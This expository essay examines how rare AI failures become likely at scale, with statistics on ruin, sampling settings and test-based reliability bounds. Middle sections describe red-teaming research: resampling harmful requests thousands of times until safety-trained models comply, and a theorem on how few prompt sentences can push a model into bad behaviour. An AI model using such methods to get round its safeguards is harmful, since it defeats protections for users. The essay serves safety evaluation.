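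This rule of thumb holds only when the sample is large enough relative to how rare the event is. The example works because the population of 250 million is much larger than a million. If the coincidence instead happened to one person in 10¹⁸ each day, the same population would wait about 11 million years for it, on average.

Some catastrophic failure can be likely even when each possible one is very unlikely. If a developer expects a particular catastrophic failure to happen 0.001 times over a system's life, it will probably never happen. But if the system has 10,000 different possible catastrophic failures, all equally rare, the developer should expect about ten of them. A list of known failures, each with a low probability, can therefore understate the total risk if it leaves out many others.

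The infinite monkey theorem is a famous example of certainty in the limit. A monkey that presses typewriter keys at random forever will, with probability 1, type the complete works of Shakespeare. Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, calculated what monkeys could type in a finite time. They assumed a keyboard with 30 keys, one keystroke per second and a working life of a billion seconds, or just over 30 years. They also considered a constant population of 200,000 chimpanzees, roughly today's number, typing until the universe runs out of usable energy in about 10^100 years.

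| Text | Chance that one chimpanzee types it in a lifetime | Chance that 200,000 type it before the universe ends |
|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | about 5% | practically 100% |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | about 1 in 10^25 | practically 100% |
| *Curious George*, a children's book of about 1,800 words | about 1 in 10^15,146 | about 6 in 10^15,043 |
| The complete works of Shakespeare | about 1 in 10^7,448,357 | about 6 in 10^7,448,254 |

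Woodcock and Falletta reject the conclusion of the infinite monkey theorem as potentially misleading in a finite universe. Their calculation doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem fixes the text and lets the time grow without limit, while their calculation fixes the time.

Each extra character makes a text 30 times less likely on any one attempt, so a few more characters turn almost certain success into almost certain failure. On these assumptions, the chimpanzees have about a 97% chance of typing a given 76-character text before the universe ends, about an 11% chance for 77 characters, and about a four-in-a-million chance for 80.

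A failure in an AI system is likely to happen eventually if its probability per trial is about 1/n or higher, where n is the number of trials. Ten years of ChatGPT traffic at the June 2025 rate would be 9.6 trillion messages. Over that many messages, a failure with a probability of one in a trillion per message would almost certainly happen, and one with a probability of one in a quadrillion would have about a 1% chance. A failure with a probability of one in 10³⁰ would be possible but too unlikely to matter in practice.

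### Failures that end the series

The second Borel–Cantelli lemma implies infinitely many failures, which is possible only if the system keeps running after each one. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) uses *ruin* to mean an irreversible failure, such as a gambler losing everything or a species dying out. It models ruin as an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave. Ruin can happen at most once in a series, so nobody can measure its frequency by counting occurrences in a single series.

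Suppose 1,000 firms each use an agent that has a 1% chance of destroying the firm on every run. After 100 runs, about 366 firms are left. A researcher who surveyed only these firms would find no failures, just as if the agent were harmless. With records from all 1,000 firms, the researcher would find about 634 failures and could estimate the risk per run quite accurately.

Only an observer who survives ruin can learn from it. Taleb and colleagues similarly write that local failure provides information for improvement and global failure does not. With AI, other firms can learn from one firm's lost database, but if a failure destroyed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it.

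Taleb and colleagues do accept one record of survival as evidence. They treat the risk from ordinary natural variations as practically zero because life on Earth has survived trillions of them over three billion years. But this record has the same weakness as the surviving firms' records. People can only look back from a planet where life survived, so they would see an unbroken record even if luck had played a large part.

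Learning by trial is dangerous when ruin is possible. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) analyses a learner that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and must stop permanently once its budget runs out. The paper shows that no strategy has the lowest probability of ruin in every environment. The learner can find out which options lose money only by trying them, and each loss brings it closer to ruin.

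### Does a constant risk make ruin certain?

Taleb and colleagues argue that someone who takes a tiny "one-off" risk of ruin, survives and then keeps taking such risks will eventually be ruined with probability 1. At a risk of one in ten thousand, their example, the chance of ruin passes 50% after about 6,900 exposures and 95% after about 30,000. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

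A possible event is certain to happen eventually if its risk stays constant and the exposures never end, but neither has to be true. A gambler who starts with ten pounds, bets one pound at a time and wins 55% of the time has only a 13% chance of ever going broke, even if they never stop playing. With fifty pounds, the chance is about 0.004%. Because the gambler's fortune tends to grow, the risk of ruin falls fast enough to leave a good chance of never going broke. If the odds were even or worse, ruin would be certain.

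Even if repeating a risk forever makes ruin certain, it also goes too far to treat ruin as inevitable when the risk is taken once. A society that takes a one in ten thousand risk of ruin and then stops has only that chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that if one such risk looks reasonable, so will the next. Their argument works well against a policy of accepting every small risk of ruin, but much less well against accepting a particular one.

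Taleb and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. They reason that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. But inaction probably carries some risk of ruin too, in which case both choices have infinite expected harm and the argument can't show which is better. They avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, but that requires a threshold, and the infinite harm gives no basis for choosing one.

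The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *what is existential security*. He considers existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about 90.46%. The risks in this series add up to 10%, and Ord recommends treating such a total as a budget for the whole future.

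The risk doesn't have to fall forever for ruin to remain unlikely. If the last stars die in a trillion years, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% by then. Ruin would still be certain over unlimited time, but the stars would very probably die first.

Whether anyone can drive the risk down like this is an empirical question. Ord argues that one generation's work, such as building institutions to manage risks, can protect many later ones, and that there may be a limited number of new technological dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a planner who weighs consumption against safety will spend more on safety. In their model the hazard first rises and then falls, and the chance of surviving forever can be above zero even if new technology would always make the world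 more dangerous without safety spending. Stopping technological growth doesn't help in their model, because a hazard that stays at a positive level eventually makes catastrophe certain. In the newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that risk is typically lowest when technology grows at some rate above zero.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts the view that humanity faces a risk of about 20% per century now but will be safe if it gets through this dangerous period. At 20% per century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64%, but it is 11% for ten centuries and about 0.001% for fifty. Long-term survival therefore depends on the dangerous period being short and the later risk being very low, and Thorstad finds the arguments for this weak. Safety research can create new risks, since technology for deflecting asteroids could also send them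 towards Earth. Countries also tend to underpay for safety that benefits everyone. Thorstad criticises the economic argument too, but he addresses an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, in which consumption drives the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands this criticism, but its hopeful result still depends on a planner who chooses the best policy, and Thorstad doubts that real governments will.

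An AI system can still be certain to fail eventually while its failure probability per trial falls, if the number of trials grows fast enough. Suppose traffic doubles every year and repairs halve the failure probability per message every year. The expected number of failures per year then stays the same, so a failure is certain eventually. If repairs instead cut the probability to a quarter each year, the expected number halves annually, and the total over all time is twice the first year's. A developer who starts at 0.01 expected failures a year would then have at most a 2% chance of ever seeing one. In the year to June 2025, ChatGPT's traffic grew almost sixfold, so the failure probability per message would have had to fall almost sixfold just to keep the expected number of failures per day constant.

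## Whether a language model can produce any output, and how this has been tested

A failure is certain to happen eventually only if, among other conditions, its probability is above zero. In theory, language models assign every possible text a probability above zero, but the software that runs them often sets some of those probabilities to exactly zero.

### Why every text is possible in theory

Softmax gives every possible next token a probability above zero, because it turns each token's score into an exponential, which is never zero. The probability of any finite text after any prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) state this result in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* for a family of models that includes transformers, the design behind today's chatbots.

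They also show that if the numbers inside a model stay within fixed bounds, which the normalisation steps in transformers ensure, the probability of the token that ends a text never falls below some fixed minimum. The same reasoning applies to every other token. For a frozen model that samples from its full distribution, each text therefore has a minimum probability that no earlier conversation can reduce, so its hazard cannot fall towards zero. If the trials never stopped, every text would eventually appear. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that such a model would solve every problem if given unlimited samples.

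### How software makes some outputs impossible

Hugging Face's *Generation*, a documentation page for the widely used Transformers library, lists greedy decoding as the default. Unless a developer turns on sampling, each query has only one possible output.

Sampling often excludes tokens too. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software sets the probability of every other token to exactly zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. In the Transformers library, k is 50 unless the model's configuration file sets another value, and p is 1, which excludes nothing. Model makers often choose other values. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* lists a temperature of 0.6 and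 a top-p of 0.9 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

In the toy example with "Sorry" and "Sure", a temperature of 0.6 lowers the chance of "Sure" from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4.6 million. A top-p of 0.9 then lowers it to zero, because "Sorry" alone holds more than 90% of the probability. But top-p filters one token at a time, without regard to what the text means. At 0.9, it keeps any token with more than a 10% chance, so a harmful reply made entirely of such tokens is still possible. The filtering makes that reply more probable by a factor of up to 1/0.9 per token, or about 38,000 over 100 tokens.

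Discarding tokens can also produce outputs that have zero probability under the model itself, such as a text that never ends because the token that would end it is always discarded. Welleck and colleagues proved that this can happen and found signs of it in real models.

Limited numerical precision also removes some outputs. In 32-bit arithmetic the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token that scores more than about 104 points below the best one gets a probability of exactly zero. The random draw can exclude tokens with much higher probabilities. JAX, a software library for running neural networks, adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. In theory, these random numbers exceed a large value g with a probability of about e⁻ᵍ, which is about one in nine million when g is 16. According to JAX's documentation, the largest number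 the default mode can draw is about 16, and sampling may be biased for events with a probability below about one in ten million. A slower mode lowers that limit to about one in 100 trillion.

These limits apply to single tokens. A failure that needs three tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, has a probability of one in a trillion, and the default sampler handles it correctly. If the failure depends on one token with a probability of one in a trillion, the sampler may never produce it. Both failures have the same probability when calculated from the model's scores.

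The random numbers used to sample a model's output come from a deterministic program that starts from a number called the seed. If the seed has 32 bits and everything else stays the same, a query can have at most about 4.3 billion different replies.

Developers can rule out outputs deliberately. The Transformers library lets them limit the number of new tokens, ban particular tokens or prevent the model from repeating a phrase. They can also add a filter that blocks harmful replies. If the filter always gives the same result for the same text, no text it flags can reach a user, but the texts it misses are as likely as before.

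### One exact text and a kind of text

A particular long text is extremely improbable even when nothing rules it out. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely a model is to write a given completion by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For a text of 100 tokens, about 75 words, the result depends on the probability the model assigns to each token.

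| Typical probability of each token | Probability of the exact 100-token text |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1 in 100,000 (a random choice from a vocabulary of that size) | 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰ |

At June 2025 traffic, a text from the second row would take about 10¹⁸ years on average to appear, even if every message to ChatGPT were the same query.

A developer who worries about a model giving instructions for a weapon would count them as a failure in any wording. The relevant measure is therefore the elicitation probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that count as a failure.

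Suppose that in the toy example, after "Sure", the model writes 100 more tokens and at each step chooses between two equally good words with equal probability. Each answer then has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁴, so nobody will ever see any given one. But there are 1.3 × 10³⁰ such answers, all of them harmful, and together they have a probability of 1 in 10,000. Excluding even a billion of them would not noticeably change that total.

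Because p_elicit is a sum over harmful answers, it is easier to show that a failure is possible than to rule it out. Anyone with access to the model's scores can write down one harmful answer and multiply its token probabilities under the settings in use. If the result is above zero, the failure is possible, and no sampling is needed to show it. The result is also a lower limit on p_elicit, usually a very loose one, because it is only one term in the sum.

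### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues tested how many of these possible failures appear in a feasible number of samples. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five small open models trained to refuse such requests, without using any jailbreak. For each request, they collected one reply from each model with greedy decoding and 10,000 replies sampled at a temperature of 1, for a total of more than 15 million sampled replies.

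| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, greedy choice | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to about five of the 313 requests with greedy decoding, and to about 232 after 10,000 samples per request. The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

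A count of requests with *at least one* harmful reply is very sensitive to mistakes by the grader, which here was a language model. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if the model always refused. Olmo-3's result of 17.9% suggests that the grader was more accurate than that, because even if every flag were a mistake, the error rate would be about one in 50,000. If the grader is equally accurate on the other models' replies, its mistakes can't explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, though they could account for a good part of Phi-4's 27%.

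The comparison with greedy choice changes both the temperature and the number of replies, so the increase is not due to repetition alone. The temperature of 1 is also higher than the 0.6 that Meta sets for its 70B model, and a lower temperature or a top-p limit would probably have removed some of the harmful replies. All five models are small and answer without a separate reasoning stage, and each conversation had only one turn. The experiment shows that a model can give a harmless answer when tested once and still produce harmful ones when sampled many times, but the percentages may be quite different for the commercial systems that most people use.

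Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times. They estimated the probability of a harmful reply by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and correcting for the difference between the two versions. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the worst rewording.

### Why the overall curve rises slowly

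Brown and colleagues had earlier found a similar rise in correct answers. They gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. Coverage often followed a power law, which means that the negative logarithm of coverage after k attempts was roughly

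−log(coverage) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. The fit was poor in some cases. And no Pythia model solved a single problem from a set of programming competitions, even in 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues suspect is because its training data contained less code.

The power law is puzzling because, if a problem has success probability p per attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks much faster than any power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this faster decline for individual mathematics problems and individual jailbreak prompts, for which "success" means a harmful reply. They attribute the slower overall decline to differences in difficulty between items. Easy items succeed within a few attempts, so the items left after many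 attempts are those with very small success probabilities.

Suppose a fifth of all requests each have a 1 in 10 chance of a harmful reply per sample, another fifth have a 1 in 100 chance, and so on down to 1 in 100,000.

| Samples per request | Requests with at least one harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 75% |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds about 20 percentage points to the share of requests that get a harmful reply, because another group of requests becomes likely to produce one. The chance for any single request does not rise this steadily. If each sample has a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply rises from about 10% after 10 samples to 99.996% after 1,000.

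Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the share of items with a single-attempt probability near p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ when p is small, then the share of items that have not yet succeeded falls as a power law in the number of attempts, with exponent b. Under mild conditions, a power law also implies this distribution of very improbable items. With b = 0.3, it takes ten times as many attempts to halve the share that have not yet succeeded. The theory also explains why Llama 3 8B's success rate rose faster than a power law in one set of jailbreak experiments, because every prompt worked within the number of attempts allowed and there was no concentration of very improbable prompts.

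The theory leaves open whether any items have a probability of exactly zero. If an item's probability is much smaller than one divided by the number of samples, the experiment will probably record no successes, just as it would if the probability were zero. Schaeffer and colleagues count the items with no successes and assume that their probabilities follow a smooth curve down to zero. On artificial data, this made their estimates of b about ten times more accurate than fitting a line to the overall results. But if a tenth of the items were impossible, coverage would stop at 90%, whereas under the power law it would approach 100%. The measured data might look much the same in both cases until coverage came close to 90%.

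### When someone chooses the prompt

So far the query has been fixed and the output random, but an attacker can search for an input that makes the unwanted output likely. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that, for almost all settings of its weights, a transformer can produce any output from some input. Each step in a transformer adds to its input x a correction f, calculated from a normalised copy of x. Normalisation keeps that copy within fixed bounds, so the size of the correction is also bounded. To reach a target y, the input must satisfy x = y − f(normalised x). The right-hand side always lies within a fixed distance of y, so it maps a large enough ball of inputs into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a map leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the required input. Jiang and Haghtalab used this approach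 to make GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article.

The inputs in this proof can be any lists of numbers, but a user can enter only tokens, each of which has a fixed list. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore say that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks through prompts. The result can't carry over in full, because a model that always picks the most likely next token gives one output per prompt. There are far fewer prompts of up to 100 tokens than texts of 200 tokens, so such prompts can't produce most of those texts.

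Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about prompts themselves. It concerns behaviours that training makes rare but doesn't remove. They describe the model as a mixture of two writers, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad one. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem assumes that:

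- α is above zero, however small.
- P₋ behaves badly after any prompt, so that its average score never rises above some negative number γ.
- The two writers are distinguishable. In a text by P₋, each new sentence is more typical of P₋ than of P₊, by more than β on average on a logarithmic scale.

Then for any small ε there is a prompt with a length of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

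after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. In other words, the model behaves almost as badly as P₋. The prompt consists of sentences that P₋ would write. Each one multiplies the odds that the text comes from P₋ by roughly e^β, so even a tiny α grows to dominate after a few sentences.

In experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues found plausible values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. If log 1/α is 18, P₋ starts with a weight of about 1 in 66 million. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of between four and five sentences. Further training that made α a thousand times smaller would add only about 1.4 sentences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the required prompt in proportion to its own length but doesn't block the attack.

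Wolf and colleagues couldn't separate a real model into P₋ and P₊, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. The original model misbehaved after roughly three sentences from this copy, about as many as the theory predicted. The behaviours they tested, such as agreeableness, were much milder than a catastrophic failure.

Softmax alone doesn't guarantee that the theorem's assumptions hold. A model that picked every word at random would give harmful sentences a positive probability, but no prompt could make them more likely. The theorem assumes a bad writer that stays consistent over many sentences. Whether a rare failure in a well-trained model comes from such a writer is an empirical question. If it does, the average failure probability over ordinary users' queries is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve.

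### Turning "eventually" into a testable claim

A single harmful reply proves that a failure is possible. No finite experiment can refute the claim that a failure will *eventually* happen, because the next sample might always be the one that fails. The claim becomes testable if its supporters specify a number of trials N and a minimum probability p₀ that the failure appears within them. If they are right, a run of N trials has at most a 1 − p₀ chance of producing no failure. With p₀ = 95%, one clean run is strong evidence against the claim, and two clean runs would happen at most once in 400 times if the claim were true.

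The results of Angell and colleagues can test a claim of this kind, such as that each of the 313 requests has at least a 50% chance of producing a harmful reply within 10,000 samples. If that were true, at least 156 requests should have produced one, on average, give or take about nine. For Olmo-3 only 56 did, so the claim is false for that model. The results don't rule out that all 313 would eventually produce a harmful reply.

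For the other 257 requests, the experiment can't tell whether Olmo-3's failure probability is zero or merely small.

| True failure probability per sample | Chance of no failure in 10,000 samples | Chance of no failure in 3 million samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | practically 0 |

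If the probability is zero, all 10,000 samples are certain to be clean, and if it is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that they all will be. Someone who first thought the two equally likely would therefore put the chance of zero at 50.25% after seeing 10,000 clean samples. Making one in a million implausible would take about 3 million clean samples per request, or nearly a billion for all 313 requests. Even then, it would still be hard to distinguish zero from one in a billion.

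## What a failure-free test record proves

The figure of 3 million clean samples for a failure probability of one in a million follows from a general rule. The chance that n independent tests all go well, (1 − p)ⁿ, is small when p is large, so anyone who sees a clean record can reject every p that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The boundary is the p at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. Since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small,

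p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% *upper confidence bound* on its failure probability is about 3/n. If the true probability were higher than that, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The bound is about one in 333 after 1,000 clean tests and one in 333,000 after a million. It rises only to 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%.

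The 95% describes the method, so a developer who applied the rule to many systems would set the bound too low for at most about one in twenty of them. The probability that this particular system's p is below its bound also depends on how plausible a low p was before the tests, so it may not be 95%.

The rule holds only if the tests resemble real use and n counts independent tests. If a developer draws 10,000 outputs for each of 1,000 randomly chosen queries and sees no failure, n is 10 million only for bounding the average failure rate over those 1,000 queries. If the risk comes from a few queries that always fail, as in System C, n is 1,000, and the bound on the failure rate across users' queries is one in 333.

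### When the tests find some failures

The exact version of the rule, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, also covers records with failures in them. If k of the n tests failed, the upper bound is the p at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. When k = 0, the sum has only one term, (1 − p)ⁿ, which leads back to the rule of three. For large n, the bounds are as follows.

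| Failures in n tests | 95% upper bound on p | Bound divided by the observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | – |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.6 |
| 10 | 17/n | 1.7 |
| 100 | 118/n | 1.2 |

A single failure raises the 95% upper bound on the failure probability by only 58%, so a developer who finds one failure in a billion tests still knows the probability is very low. Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end for zero failures in n tests is 3.7/n.

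### The cost of covering a billion uses

Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance of any failure in a billion uses. The aggregate risk formula, 1 − e^(−np), then requires np to be at most 0.051, so p can be at most about 5 in 100 billion. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3/p, or about 58 billion, tests without a failure, which is about 58 times as many trials as the system will face in service.

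The factor of 58 is ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), so it depends only on the two percentages and is the same for any deployment. Testing for a year of ChatGPT messages at the June 2025 rate would take 56 trillion failure-free tests. Even a developer who would accept a 50% chance of a failure would need 4.3 times as many failure-free tests as uses.

A system that only just meets the requirement, with a failure probability of 5 in 100 billion, would also very probably fail the test, because it has a 5% chance of getting through 58 billion trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a failure probability about 13 times lower, or one in 260 billion.

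### The odds of surviving what comes next

Bayesian statistics treats p itself as uncertain. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a set of beliefs about p before the tests, and updates it with the results. The simplest prior is uniform, with every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n clean tests, the belief in each value becomes (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of surviving N further trials is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ under that belief:

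∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1), integrating from 0 to 1

When N = n, this probability is about one half. A system that has passed a million tests has even odds of getting through another million trials without a failure, and a 0.1% chance of getting through a billion. For a 95% chance of getting through N trials, n must be about 19 × N. This is less than the 58 × N above because the Bayesian calculation averages over all plausible values of p, while the confidence bound uses a pessimistic one.

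Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for time instead of trials. After t₀ hours without a failure, an observer with no prior knowledge should put the chance of lasting another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). They were considering the usual requirement for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. That target is sensible because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. But to have even odds that the software will last another billion hours, the observer must first watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

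### Why running more copies doesn't solve the problem

Testing many copies in parallel shortens the wait for a first failure, but not by enough for aircraft. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The average wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000.

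Repairing the software as failures turn up doesn't avoid the long testing time either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from records of a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over its first six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, so each remaining one takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces the failure probability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

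Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that are rarely used and quick to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing in their example takes 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second in service, but only 16 days for a system that handles one a month. Similarly, if an AI system makes one important decision a month, its developer could test it on millions of simulated decisions. For a popular chatbot, the developer can run tests on as many machines as it can afford, but 58 tests for every use would take 58 times the computing power of the service itself.

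### Where prior confidence comes from

The uniform prior is too gloomy for most real products. It implies a 99.9% chance that the system fails more than once in every thousand uses, which nobody believes about a product that is ready for release. Littlewood and Strigini admit that their own ignorant prior is unrealistic too, so they also tried a family of priors described by two numbers, a and b. These work like an imaginary earlier record of a failures in b hours. After a clean test of t₀ hours, the chance of lasting another t hours is

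((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

They then asked what an observer must believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the software has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In two of their solutions, nearly all of that confidence was there before the test. In one, with prior parameters a = 0.11 and b = 837, the observer starts by putting the chance at 46%, and the 1,000 hours raise it to 50%. In the other, the observer starts at 49.9%.

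Priors that allow for a flawless system can give very different answers. Suppose three people see the same million failure-free tests and want to know the chance of no failure in the next billion uses.

| Belief before the tests | Chance of no failure in the next billion uses |
|---|---|
| Every p is equally likely | 0.1% |
| 50% chance of no flaw at all; otherwise every p is equally likely | 99.9999% |
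| 50% chance of no flaw at all; otherwise p is one in 100 million | 50% |

The person in the second row thinks a flawed system would almost certainly have failed within a million tests, so they treat a clean record as nearly conclusive. The person in the third row thinks a flawed system would have passed 99% of the time, so they have learned almost nothing. A test rules out flaws that cause failures often enough to show up during it. Beliefs about flaws that cause rarer failures have to come from other sources, and the faults that appear once in 5,000 years suggest that such flaws are common in large programs.

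Engineers can also gain confidence in a bridge by testing it with heavier loads than it will ever carry, because a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of inputs rather than from too much of some measurable stress. Language models seem no better in this respect, given how much rewording changed Angell and colleagues' results.

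A developer's past successes are weaker evidence that its next product will meet its reliability target than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced n successful products out of n, and the observer had no prior opinion of the method, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has an 8% chance of missing its target. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs. The argument is probably weaker still for AI, because developers change the data, training methods and abilities from one model to the next, and nobody knows whether an earlier model reached a failure rate of one in a trillion.

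Mathematical proof can in principle replace testing, but it applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For a chatbot, nobody has a formal description of a dangerous answer. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining all these kinds of evidence gives somewhat more confidence than any one alone, but not nearly enough to establish failure rates as low as one in a billion.

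Some regulators have responded by requiring less of the software. At the time of the 1993 paper, British nuclear guidelines barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also had to rely on separate protection. Aviation guidelines set no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no estimation method was trustworthy enough. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying the product by a method that cannot show it.

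Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed the argument and found it still valid. They said the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence, and that they had not set a fixed ceiling, as many readers had assumed they did. They also thought engineers should collect evidence about the probability that a program is free of faults. The rows in the table above differ in this kind of belief.

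### The driverless car record

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how many miles driverless cars would have to cover to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

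The 275 million miles are the minimum, because the calculation assumes no deaths. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with three to about 710 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that it would take about 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate near that of human drivers to within 20%. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, 11 billion miles would give an 80% chance of showing that they are safer at all. They concluded that nobody could prove the safety of driverless cars by test-driving them before release.

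Ten years later, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, has almost reached the minimum. Its published figures for five metropolitan areas total 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes.

Those two numbers imply about 58 such crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo. For three failures, the exact bound is 7.8 divided by 271 million miles, or 2.9 serious crashes per 100 million miles, compared with about 21 for human drivers. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but Waymo calculated the human figure itself, from police reports and local mileage. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, covered about 50 million earlier miles and found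 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and according to the French news report *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Clubic), it does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the 95% upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. The bound on serious crashes, 2.9 per 100 million miles, also applies to fatal ones, but it is well above the human death rate.

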